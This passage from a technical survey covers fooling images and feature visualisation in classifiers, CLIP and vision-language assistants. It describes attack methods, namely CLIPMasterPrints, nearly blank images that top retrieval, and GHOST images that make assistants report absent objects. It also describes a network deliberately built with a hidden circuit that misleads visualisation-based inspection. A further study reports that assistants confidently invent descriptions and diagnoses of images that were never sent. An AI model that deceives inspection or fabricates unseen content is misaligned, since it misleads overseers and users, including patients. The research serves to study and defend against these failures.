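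They concluded that Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary algorithms were more than the task required, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the geometric patterns in the evolved images came from the search method. Their own threshold of 50% is much easier to reach than 99.99%, and there is less competition among ten categories than among 1,000. Still, the point about patterns also applies to gradient images, because many different images can reach a high score and the search method helps determine which ones a researcher sees.

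### Why an unconstrained search produces static

Without constraints, the search usually fills the image with high-frequency patterns, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Olah and colleagues found that a long search also tends to bring out some of the features the network detects in real photographs, but these patterns dominate the image. Carefully tuning the step size did not fix this.

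Olah and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Many layers move their filters two pixels at a time or keep only the largest value in each small block. On the backward pass, some pixels therefore receive a larger gradient than their neighbours, in a chequerboard pattern, and repeated steps build this pattern into the image.

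The same difficulty arises in newer networks and in searches that target something other than a category score. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that a plain search for images matching a concept inside a network often produces high-frequency artefacts. The usual remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random during the search. This disrupts patterns that depend on the exact alignment of pixels but leaves features such as an ear recognisable. *SALVE* (2025) combines these random changes with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

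Olah and colleagues arrange the constraints from weak to strong. A weak constraint lets the search find patterns that never occur in real use. A strong one produces realistic pictures but makes it unclear how much of the picture came from the network under study.

### A learned image prior

A prior here is anything that steers the search towards natural-looking images, whatever the target. Blurring is a simple, hand-made prior. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) replaced it with a generator, a second network trained on ImageNet to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image.

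The search then changes the code y instead of the pixels. It maximises

Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where G(y) is the generated image, Φ_h is the target unit's response to it, and λ is a small constant, 0.005. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The program also keeps each number in the code within the range typical of real photographs. Static is almost out of reach, because the generator rarely draws it. Many of the pictures look nearly photographic, with a whole table lamp or a whole bird in the middle.

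The lamp might have come from the generator rather than the classifier. To test this, the researchers trained three new classifiers, each on 2,000 categories. The first thousand were the ordinary ImageNet categories, and the second thousand held altered copies of the same photographs. For one classifier, they cut each copy into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random. For another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the copies. They then ran the search with the same generator as before. Targets from the ordinary categories gave ordinary pictures, and targets from the altered categories gave cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail. If the generator had imposed the same kind of lamp on every search, the results would not have differed in this way.

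A similar test used categories such as "school bus", for which the method usually showed only part of the object. Only about 2% of the training photographs in that category showed the bus in a standard, complete view, compared with 31% for "table lamp". The researchers moved the standard views into a separate category and trained a new classifier. The search for that category produced images of entire buses with wheels and windows.

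Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that even the classifier's last layer retains a good deal of overall structure, contrary to what Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had inferred in 2014 from repeated fox ears. The altered copies support this conclusion, because the classifier had to distinguish cut-up objects from whole ones. But that training set also made the arrangement of parts essential to the label, which ordinary ImageNet training does not.

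Other results in the same paper show how much the generator matters. The researchers compared generators trained to rebuild photographs from different layers of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Codes from the early, convolutional layers produced pictures made of repeated fragments, while codes from the later, fully connected layers produced pictures with coherent structure. The classifier and its scores were the same in both cases. The pictures also got worse when the target was GoogLeNet or ResNet-50, both more accurate than CaffeNet, although the greater depth of these networks may have made the search harder.

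The researchers chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. Even among this generator's images, they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

More recent work uses stronger priors. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt from which a diffusion model, a generator of realistic pictures, produces a picture that raises the score of a chosen category or unit. The classifier influences the choice of words, and the diffusion model has already been trained to draw what they describe. Such a picture can suggest what a classifier responds to, but its realism is not evidence about the classifier.

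### Classifiers trained against perturbations

Another way to get legible pictures is to leave the search almost free and change the network. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand small perturbations. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises

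E[ max L(x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss, x is an image with label y, and the maximum runs over all changes δ smaller than a set limit. For each training image, the program first looks for the small change that hurts the classifier most, then adjusts the weights to get that altered image right. A classifier trained in this way cannot rely on details that a tiny change would erase.

The researchers made each picture by taking 60 gradient steps towards the target category, staying within a fixed distance of the starting image. They used no blurring, generator or other image prior during the search. The objective was the ordinary classification loss, which depends on the softmax output, so raising a softmax output does not in itself produce static.

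The pictures contain recognisable animals and objects. The paper shows randomly selected examples and reports two standard measures of quality. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many categories. The ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real training photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. On this measure, the ImageNet pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4.

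Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their pictures being, in effect, adversarial examples. Such examples often fool other networks, and the Inception Score depends on another network's confidence. The better score may therefore be another case of false confidence, which makes the Fréchet distance more informative here.

The starting images complicate the comparison with ordinary classifiers. For each category, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of its training photographs and drew the starting images from it. These blurred images already contain the category's typical colours and rough layout. But the method also turned photographs of one category into recognisable members of another, and hand-drawn sketches into realistic animals, so the starting images cannot fully explain the results.

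A classifier trained to tell horses from zebras, with a different limit on the perturbations, appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. Gradient ascent towards "horse" failed to turn zebras into plausible horses. Robust training makes the images reflect more closely what the network has learned, which in this case was the background.

This training can reduce accuracy. The network behind the ImageNet pictures labelled only 45% of photographs correctly, compared with 57% for AlexNet. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a milder version that retains high accuracy, and finds that the gradients become more structured as the perturbations used in training get larger. A designer may therefore have to trade accuracy on photographs against legibility under gradient ascent.

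### Searching at several resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed how the search stores the image but kept the network and the target score the same. They used CLIP, an image-text model that turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of 512 numbers each. CLIP scores the match by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The search uses this score in place of a category's logit, without a softmax.

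The search builds a picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a sum of layers:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) ).

Each layer P_r is a colour image of r by r pixels, with r running from 1 to 224. The program enlarges all the layers to full size, adds them up, and uses the tanh function to squeeze the result into the valid brightness range. Each gradient step changes every layer.

A simplified case shows why this favours broad shapes. Suppose one value in the 28-by-28 layer controls a block of 64 pixels. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of those pixels. If brightening any of them would raise the score, the 64 gradients add up, and one step changes the whole block a lot. If half are positive and half negative, as in static, they cancel, and the value hardly changes. Only the finest layers can build static, and they don't get this advantage from summing.

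Fort and Whitaker ran 100 steps, using 32 randomly shifted copies with added noise at each step, and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models. In a comparison of example images, changing the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Using the shifts, the noise and the three models added some structure, and adding the layers produced a coherent picture. The layers were not enough without the shifts and noise. Other example images show volcanic eruptions, a winter night in Cambridge and recognisable national flags. In the image they analysed, fine detail is weaker than coarse structure by about the same ratio as in natural photographs.

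The constraint still allows static, because the full-size layer could produce any image by itself. Olah and colleagues had made the same point about related methods, which change the path of the search but not the location of the maxima. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) uses a stricter constraint. It fixes the strength of every spatial frequency at its average over natural photographs and lets the search change only how the waves line up. Static has far too much fine detail to meet this constraint.

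The layers don't prevent every shortcut to a high CLIP score. Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the target, because otherwise the search tended to produce pictures with the description written in them. They also added phrases to improve the rendering and to prevent several pictures from being combined in one. The pictures are therefore legible partly because of phrases chosen by hand.

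They suggest that all discriminative models have some latent ability to generate images. Their evidence is narrower, consisting mostly of example pictures made with CLIP models. Some of those models worked badly for no obvious reason, and quality varied between runs. CLIP learned from whole descriptions, so its success is little evidence that a classifier trained on 1,000 single labels, such as AlexNet, would do as well. Still, *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes this approach, gradient ascent with a fixed CLIP model, as a widely used way of making artistic images and designs.

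### Where the legibility comes from

The network may have learned a usable representation of the object, even though an unconstrained search can reach a high score without using it. Alternatively, the constraint itself may make the image recognisable, with little contribution from the network.

The second reading cannot explain the results obtained with simpler constraints. Weight decay, blurring and image layers can make a picture smooth, but they contain no information about foxes or volcanoes, so the shape of a fox's ear has to come from the network's weights. *Probing the Probes* adds a small piece of supporting evidence. Using the same search method, it found that the pictures for "boat" contained more water when the target came from whole photographs than when it came from boats separated from their backgrounds. A learned generator, however, already contains a great deal of information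 about how objects look, so each use of one needs a control like the cut-up photographs.

An ordinary classifier seems to contain enough information to guide the drawing of an object, but its score does not require an image to look like that object. The first reading therefore goes too far if it means that the classifier has everything it needs and only the search is at fault. AlexNet gave 99.99% confidence to images that people could not recognise, so what it had learned about lions did not rule out static. Robust training is further evidence that the network matters, since changing it was enough to make a nearly unconstrained search produce legible pictures.

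Even a legible picture may not show how the network handles photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used Olah and colleagues' method to make pictures for GoogLeNet's classes. They then measured whether a picture of, say, a crocodile activated the same units as photographs of crocodiles. On their scale, photographs of different categories have a similarity of 0, and two photographs of the same category have a similarity of 1. The similarity between the pictures and the photographs was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, nearer the output that the search had been raising.

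Geirhos and colleagues also built a network to produce deliberately misleading pictures. They added a small circuit that detects whether an input is a photograph or an image from gradient ascent, with 99.49% accuracy on test images. For photographs, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. For images from gradient ascent, the circuit swapped the category scores, so that a search for one category produced a picture of another. Ordinary training is unlikely to create such a circuit, but the example shows that a clear picture and a correct label can depend on different parts of a network.

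The comparison inside GoogLeNet is more relevant to ordinary classifiers, and it weakens the idea that constrained ascent recovers the same concept the network uses to classify photographs. However, it covered only one network and one way of making the pictures. The more realistic pictures from a learned generator or a robust classifier might be processed more like photographs.

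## Fooling images and missing images in models that join vision and language

Fort and Whitaker made their images of volcanoes and flags by raising a CLIP score under constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. Without such constraints, a search can raise the same score with an image that shows nothing recognisable. CLIP also accepts any caption, so one image can score highly for many captions at once. Assistants that answer questions about pictures can also fail by describing a picture that nobody sent.

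### How CLIP scores a caption

CLIP compares two lists of numbers, called embeddings, which it gets from one encoder for images and another for text. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. If g(x) is the embedding of image x and f(c) is the embedding of caption c, the score is

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖).

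The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24 divided by 25, or 0.96. The score is the cosine of the angle between the lists, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In practice, a photograph and a fitting caption score only about 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. This does not mean a 30% chance that the caption is right, because CLIP computes each caption's score separately and the scores do not sum to one. To turn them into probabilities, a program can multiply the scores for a chosen list of captions by a constant (about 100 in CLIP) and apply softmax. Three captions that score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 then get probabilities of about 0.993,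 0.007 and almost zero. As with logits, only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 0.13, 0.08 and 0.03 would give the same probabilities.

Image search does not use a softmax. It ranks all the images by their scores for one caption, so here the level of the scores does matter. An image that scores 0.4 ranks above every photograph that scores 0.3, whatever the image shows.

### One image for many captions

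The fooling images of 2014 each imitated one category. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single image that would match every caption in a list better than the real pictures did. The name refers to artificial fingerprints that match many people's fingers.

Their search maximises the lowest of the image's scores over all the captions c₁ to c_n:

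min( s(x, c₁), …, s(x, c_n) ).

Suppose the real photographs score 0.30 for each of three captions. An image with scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.10 has a higher average than one with 0.33 for all three, but it scores below the photographs on the third caption, while the second image scores above them on every caption. Raising the minimum score makes the search focus on whichever caption currently fits worst.

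The researchers ran this search in three ways:

- **From random pixels.** They followed the gradient for 1,000 steps, which requires the model's weights. The result looks much like noise.
- **Through an image decoder.** An evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the scores, varied 7,056 numbers that a decoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion turned into a picture. Searching all 338,688 pixel values directly would have been too much for it. The run took 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each.
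- **From an existing picture.** They followed the gradient again, but no pixel value could move by more than 15 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The picture stays recognisable, with visible artefacts. It is therefore closer to a perturbed image than to a fooling image, although the changes are larger than usual in that field. Limits of 10 steps or fewer gave poor results.

The first test used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, including the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica". CLIP matched the real artworks well, scoring each between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and no more than 0.20 with any other. In the second test, the captions named 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and the researchers counted how many validation photographs in those classes scored lower than the fooling image. They repeated the count for the other 975 classes, which the search had not used.

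| Search | Scores on the ten titles | Photographs beaten in the 25 target classes | Photographs beaten in the other 975 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Through a decoder | 0.32 to 0.38 | 97.92% | 74.02% |
| From an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 | 99.76% | 88.63% |

With 50 validation photographs in each class, 99.92% means that the image outscored all but one of 1,250. Among the artworks, the image made from random pixels easily outscored the original for every title, but the decoder's image only matched the score of "Las Meninas" to two decimal places.

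CLIP also scored these images against the caption "Random noise image". Ordinary static got 0.28 and the image from random pixels got 0.24, well above the 0.12 to 0.18 for the real artworks. CLIP's embedding therefore reflects the image's resemblance to noise, but a search for "Mona Lisa" does not measure that resemblance.

The spread to untargeted classes may occur because many ImageNet classes are closely related. ImageNet's organisers took them from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree. To test this explanation, Freiberger and colleagues made images for half the terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". The images scored only slightly lower on most of the remaining terms. Relatedness may not explain all of the spread, though, because when 25 classes are chosen at random, many of the other 975 have no close relative among them. Some may come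 from properties that captions in general share.

The researchers also made images for longer lists of classes, and an image that targeted all 1,000 classes still scored as well as or better than most of the photographs. They then made new images for three other models, starting from an existing picture. BLIP and SigLIP, two later image-text models, gave the fooling images clearly higher scores than the photographs. A CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder scored the fooling images and the photographs about equally. The researchers made the images for each model separately, so these results don't show whether an image made for one model would fool another.

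### The modality gap

CLIP places image embeddings and text embeddings in separate regions. The distance between the regions, called the modality gap, accounts for the low similarity scores of well-matched pairs. Freiberger and colleagues proposed that this gap also makes the fooling images possible. Photographs cannot score above about 0.3 with captions, but an image unlike any photograph may lie outside the image region and closer to many captions at once.

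To test this, they moved the two regions closer together. They calculated the average image embedding and the average text embedding, then shifted every image embedding towards the text region by a quarter of the distance between the averages. They shifted every text embedding by the same amount in the opposite direction, which halved the distance between the averages. They chose a quarter because it kept most of the model's accuracy.

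After the shift, the existing images scored higher than only 1.3% to 3.2% of the photographs in the target classes. This fall is weak evidence for the explanation, since the search had fitted those images closely to the old scores. Searching again with the shift in place is a harder test, and the new images scored higher than 39% to 63% of the photographs, compared with 98% to nearly 100% before the shift. The gap therefore seems to matter, but the model is still vulnerable to anyone who can repeat the search.

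The recognisable picture from the third search looks much like the photograph it started from, yet the cosine similarity between their embeddings is only 0.29. This is also consistent with the idea that the images lie outside the usual image region.

Two other countermeasures had similar limits. In one, the researchers retrained CLIP to match noise and newly evolved fooling images to a special caption. The retrained model gave the original fooling image a low score, but a new search found another that scored about as high as real photographs. In the other, they trained a separate network to detect images made from existing pictures, with 99.01% accuracy. Its training and test images came from the same search procedure, so this figure does not show how well it detects images made in another way or designed to evade it.

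More recent work suggests that a modality gap is not necessary for this kind of failure. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) adapted SPOOF, the random search that changes one pixel value at a time, to embeddings. Starting from a white canvas, the search raised the image's cosine similarity to a chosen target instead of a classifier's confidence. After 50,000 trials, the images for CLIP scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes and 0.18 for the blank canvas. The search had changed about 440 of 150,528 values. Changing the same number at random had almost no effect, so sparse dots alone do not produce the match.

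The researchers then applied the search to DINOv3, a model trained on images without text, using the average embedding of each ImageNet class as a target. For 85.8% of the classes, the nearly blank image was closer to its intended class average than to any of the other 999. DINOv3 has no text region, so a gap between text and images cannot be the cause. The search on CLIP was substantially harder when the target was an image embedding instead of a caption, so the gap may still make CLIP easier to fool.

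These images can rank above real photographs in searches of a large collection. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues added 1,000 of them, one per class, to the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs and searched for each class by caption. In 32.1% of the searches, the nearly blank image for that class came first. However, the images worked poorly on other models, even a CLIP model with a different image patch size. Compressing, cropping, blurring or resizing the images also made them less effective.

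BiomedCLIP, an image-text model for medicine, ranked a nearly black canvas above 500 real chest X-rays as a match for a radiology report. The researchers then gave the canvas to Qwen3-VL-8B, an assistant that answers in words, and asked whether it was a lung X-ray. The assistant described it as a black image with no diagnostic content. It had no access to the real X-rays, which the search had ranked lower, so it could not help with the diagnosis. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows that an assistant can recognise a meaningless image despite its high embedding score.

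### Objects that are not there

In a vision-language assistant, a vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A language model takes these vectors and the question and produces an answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to each token. For a yes-or-no question about an object, the probability of "Yes" plays a role similar to a classifier's confidence.

Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, used that probability to generate pictures that make an assistant report an absent object. They started from photographs that did not contain the object, such as a banana on a plate with no knife, and kept only those for which the assistant correctly answered "No". They then adjusted the photograph's CLIP embedding, c, to minimise

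−log p("Yes" | question, Π(c)) + λ₁ · cos(c, object) + λ₂ · ‖c − c₀‖².

Π is a small network that converts a CLIP embedding into the vectors that the assistant's language model takes as input. The first term pushes the answer towards "Yes". The second keeps the embedding away from text that names the object, and the third keeps it near c₀, the embedding of the original photograph. A diffusion model then redrew the photograph from the adjusted embedding. The researchers discarded any picture in which an object detector found the object.

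The method succeeded for 2,816 of 9,423 photographs (29.9%) with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28.1% with LLaVA-v1.6 and 32.4% with GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Forty people looked at the pictures made for the first two models. They said the object was absent in 86.3% of responses for Qwen2.5-VL and 89% for LLaVA. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be correct or ambiguous answers.

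GPT-4o also wrongly answered "Yes" to pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL 66.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 58.6% of the time. Both models are now old, and the figures do not apply to their successors. These pictures transfer between models more readily than nearly blank images do, perhaps because their misleading details are visible and meaningful. In the banana picture, for example, the stem now resembles the edge of a knife.

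People can recognise the scene in these pictures, so they are not fooling images in the strict sense. But as with the red stitching in the 2014 "baseball", a part or a hint of an object can be enough for a confident answer. In what they describe as a small trial, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL further on such pictures, and its score on POPE, a benchmark about which objects a picture contains, rose from 88.7 to 93.2.

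### Images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent commercial models questions about images without including any image. They wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged the answers, counting an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

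On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. Some answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to name a celestial object, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon.

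The rates were lower in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces used for the experiment, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised them to similar levels. Software that passes along such a notice after an upload fails could accidentally cause the error.

When asked about missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease more often than it answered "normal". The researchers asked the model to describe and diagnose five kinds of image, from chest X-rays to skin moles, 200 times each. Each request came with a notice that one image was attached, although none was. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were also common.

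Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding with the pictures removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, partly through chance. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of questions correctly with images and 44% without them, so it kept 71% of its usual accuracy. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, about a third of its usual accuracy, so GPT-5.1 did well above chance without images. Its accuracy fell on most question categories when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for a guess. They infer that the model works differently when it proceeds as though it has an image, but they have not identified the mechanism.

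A missing image causes a different failure from a fooling image, whose pixels produce the high score and usually have to be searched for. When the image is missing, the content of the answer comes from the question and from what the model learned in training. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, found that language models learn a good deal about the visual world from text alone, which helps explain why invented descriptions sound plausible. Ordinary software can detect a missing image by checking whether a file has arrived, but that check will pass a fooling image.

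The two failures share a cause in training. A classifier without a "none of these" category never learns to reject an image, and an assistant trained only on questions with suitable pictures never learns to decline. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, make the second point precisely. They compare the best possible model that uses the image V with the best possible model that sees only the question Q. The difference between their average losses in predicting the answer A is

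H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the pictures and predicts those proportions loses only about 0.29 bits per question compared with one that always sees the right colour. If the two colours were equally common, the loss would be a full bit. Training therefore gives little incentive to use the image when the question already suggests the answer. And since absent images do not occur in the training data, no answer to them, however confident, adds to the loss. The argument concerns ideal models and does not prove that any particular assistant ignores its images.

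A model can also ignore an image it has received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the answer alone cannot reveal this, so the study compares a model's answers with and without the image and tests whether the model's internal activations contain a sign of the difference.

### Blank images, noise and newer assistants

Blank and irrelevant pictures fall between fooling images and missing images, because the model receives pixels but they contain no evidence for an answer. Ahmed and colleagues asked ten open models the same 1,000 questions with the right picture, a black one, a wrong picture from the same field and a wrong picture from another field. When the picture was unsuitable, the models answered as if it supported the question 45% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest overall rate, with 73.9% on black pictures, 37.5% on wrong pictures from the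 same field and 23.7% on those from another field. Human checks suggest that the automatic judge counted too many answers as errors, so the true rates are probably lower.

Training the models to decline all three kinds of unsuitable picture brought the overall rates down to between 3% and 18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it also raised the rate of failing to answer on suitable pictures from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%. When the researchers added only black pictures to the ordinary training data, the model declined every black picture but still accepted 91.6% of the wrong pictures. CLIP's special caption likewise worked on the kind of input used in training but failed on a new kind.

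Some newer open models do much better on blank pictures. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, found that the Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, whereas the older Pixtral-12B answered in 72%. The result seems to depend on how a test lets a model decline. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to its questions and found that Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of heavily noisy images, but for only 5% of heavily blackened ones and never when the image was missing. The corresponding figures for Gemma-3-12B were 78%, 9% and 0%. The other five models chose "unknown" for at most 16% of the noisy images. Wording also matters, as Ahmed and colleagues found when telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its error rate on unsuitable pictures, from 44.7% to 89.9%.

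It is also unclear whether larger models are safer. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, Ahmed and colleagues found that the error rate on unsuitable pictures fell from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion. Hong and Quan found that one kind of error, in which the blank picture affected the model internally but the model invented an answer anyway, rose from 25.5% to 40.1% between the same two sizes. A larger model could make more errors of this kind but fewer overall.

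Nobody had optimised these blank, noisy or wrong pictures against the models. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, however, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025) showed optimised, noise-like images to commercial assistants and asked for a description. GPT-5.1 described a football match, and o3 described an educational display about cells. Gemini 3.0 reported corrupted static or noise, and Grok 4 refused to help. The test was small and gives examples instead of rates, but it suggests that responses differed widely between assistants of the same period.

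No one appears to have published a measurement of how often the leading commercial assistants of late 2026 accept noise or fooling images as pictures of something. The closest tests from 2026 are hard to interpret. When Ahmed and colleagues sent GPT-5.5 questions without images, it returned an empty response 78.9% of the time, and it did so 38.4% of the time even with the image. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) compared models' control decisions on real, blank and noisy frames. Kimi K3, one of the newer models, changed its decision 79.2% of the time when it received the identical frame again, so a changed decision on a noisy frame is weak evidence about its vision.

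Asking an assistant how confident it is may not help. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, showed Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each, then degraded the photographs in several ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% across all versions. In the darkest and noisiest version, its average stated confidence was 87%, although its accuracy had fallen from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance.

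The probabilities the same model gave to the words of its answers were more useful on milder damage, usually separating right answers from wrong ones with a score above 90%. On the darkest photographs, that score fell to 62%, while the average probability dropped by less than six percentage points. The study covers two small models and one kind of question, and the near-constant 90% may partly reflect the prompt.

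## Mathematical explanations of high confidence far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues based their leading hypothesis on the fact that a discriminative model assigns every possible image to some category. The region it labels "lion" may be far larger than the part occupied by pictures of lions, so a search can go deep into the region without coming near any of those pictures.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1,888, possible images of that size. A classifier with ten categories assigns every one of them to a digit, so some digit must receive at least a tenth of them, although the training set has only about 6,000 examples of it.

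The size of a region explains why a meaningless image gets a label, but not why the label has high confidence. A classifier could give each of the ten digits a probability of 10% throughout the parts of the input space with no training data. Confidence is high there only if the logits move further apart as an image moves away from the boundary between categories. Most of the mathematical work is about why the logits behave this way.

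### Many small changes in one direction

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every pixel changes by the same small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the changes then push the score the same way. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the score rises by

ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and a change of 0.5 per pixel, the score rises by 0.5 × 0.05 × 784 = 19.6. If two categories were tied before, the confidence in one of them is now within about three billionths of 1.

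The direction of the changes matters much more than their size. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.5 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.7.

The image can also stay within the valid range. If it starts as plain grey, with every pixel at 0.5, the changes turn each pixel black or white. If the signs of the weights are irregular, the result looks like static. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s and found that the pattern of signs had no obvious connection with either digit. Changing each pixel by 0.25 according to that pattern raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

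Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. To support this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 along a single direction and plotted a network's ten logits, which formed curves made of nearly straight segments. Wrong labels persisted over long stretches, and the predictions became extreme once the image was far from any digit. This is one example from one network, but it shows the behaviour that the large-region hypothesis depends on.

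Shared linear behaviour might also explain why some images that fool one network also fool another. When a deep network and a one-layer softmax classifier both misclassified a perturbed digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. Fooling images transfer much less reliably between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, so a shared linear component can be only part of what those networks have learned.

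### A theorem about ReLU networks

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is approximate for deep networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved an exact result for a large class of these networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, t). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a tiny network has one input x and one hidden unit, max(0, 2x − 1), and its output is three times that unit plus 1. When x is below 0.5, the unit is off, meaning its value is zero, and the output is 1. When x is above 0.5, the unit is on and the output is 6x − 2, so the graph is two straight pieces joined at a corner.

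A full-sized network works the same way. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every layer is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, and a chain of affine functions is itself affine. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, with one affine formula in each. Such functions are called piecewise affine. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling keep the network piecewise affine, as does leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

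The theorem states that for almost any input x, if all its values are multiplied by a number α, the network's confidence in some category tends to 1 as α grows without limit. The only condition is that no two categories have logits with exactly the same slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. It fails where the logits are constant, for example in a region where every unit of the last hidden layer is off, but then the conclusion can fail only for inputs that end up in that region as α grows.

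The proof follows the input outwards along a straight line from zero:

1. **The line ends up in one region for good.** Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can't come back. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. **From there on, each logit is a straight-line function of α.** In that last region, the logit for category k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the slopes for that category and a_k is a constant.
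3. **One category has the steepest rise.** Because the slopes differ, two categories can tie only for exceptional choices of x, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input.
4. **The steepest category takes over.** If k is that category, its confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_l − v_k) · x + a_l − a_k)),

where the sum runs over all the other categories l. Each (v_l − v_k) · x is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the confidence tends to 1.

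With two categories whose logits differ by α, the confidence is 0.731 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. The input's pattern stays the same as α increases, and only its values get larger.

Adjusting the softmax after training does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant T. With T = 10, the example reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at α = 100 instead of α = 10. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs will therefore accept inputs that are far enough away. Adding an ordinary "none of these" class does not guarantee rejection either, because its logit is also a linear function of α and another class's logit may rise faster.

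### Why radial basis function networks differ

An RBF network scores an input by its closeness to stored examples. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the logit for category k is

z_k(x) = Σ c_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

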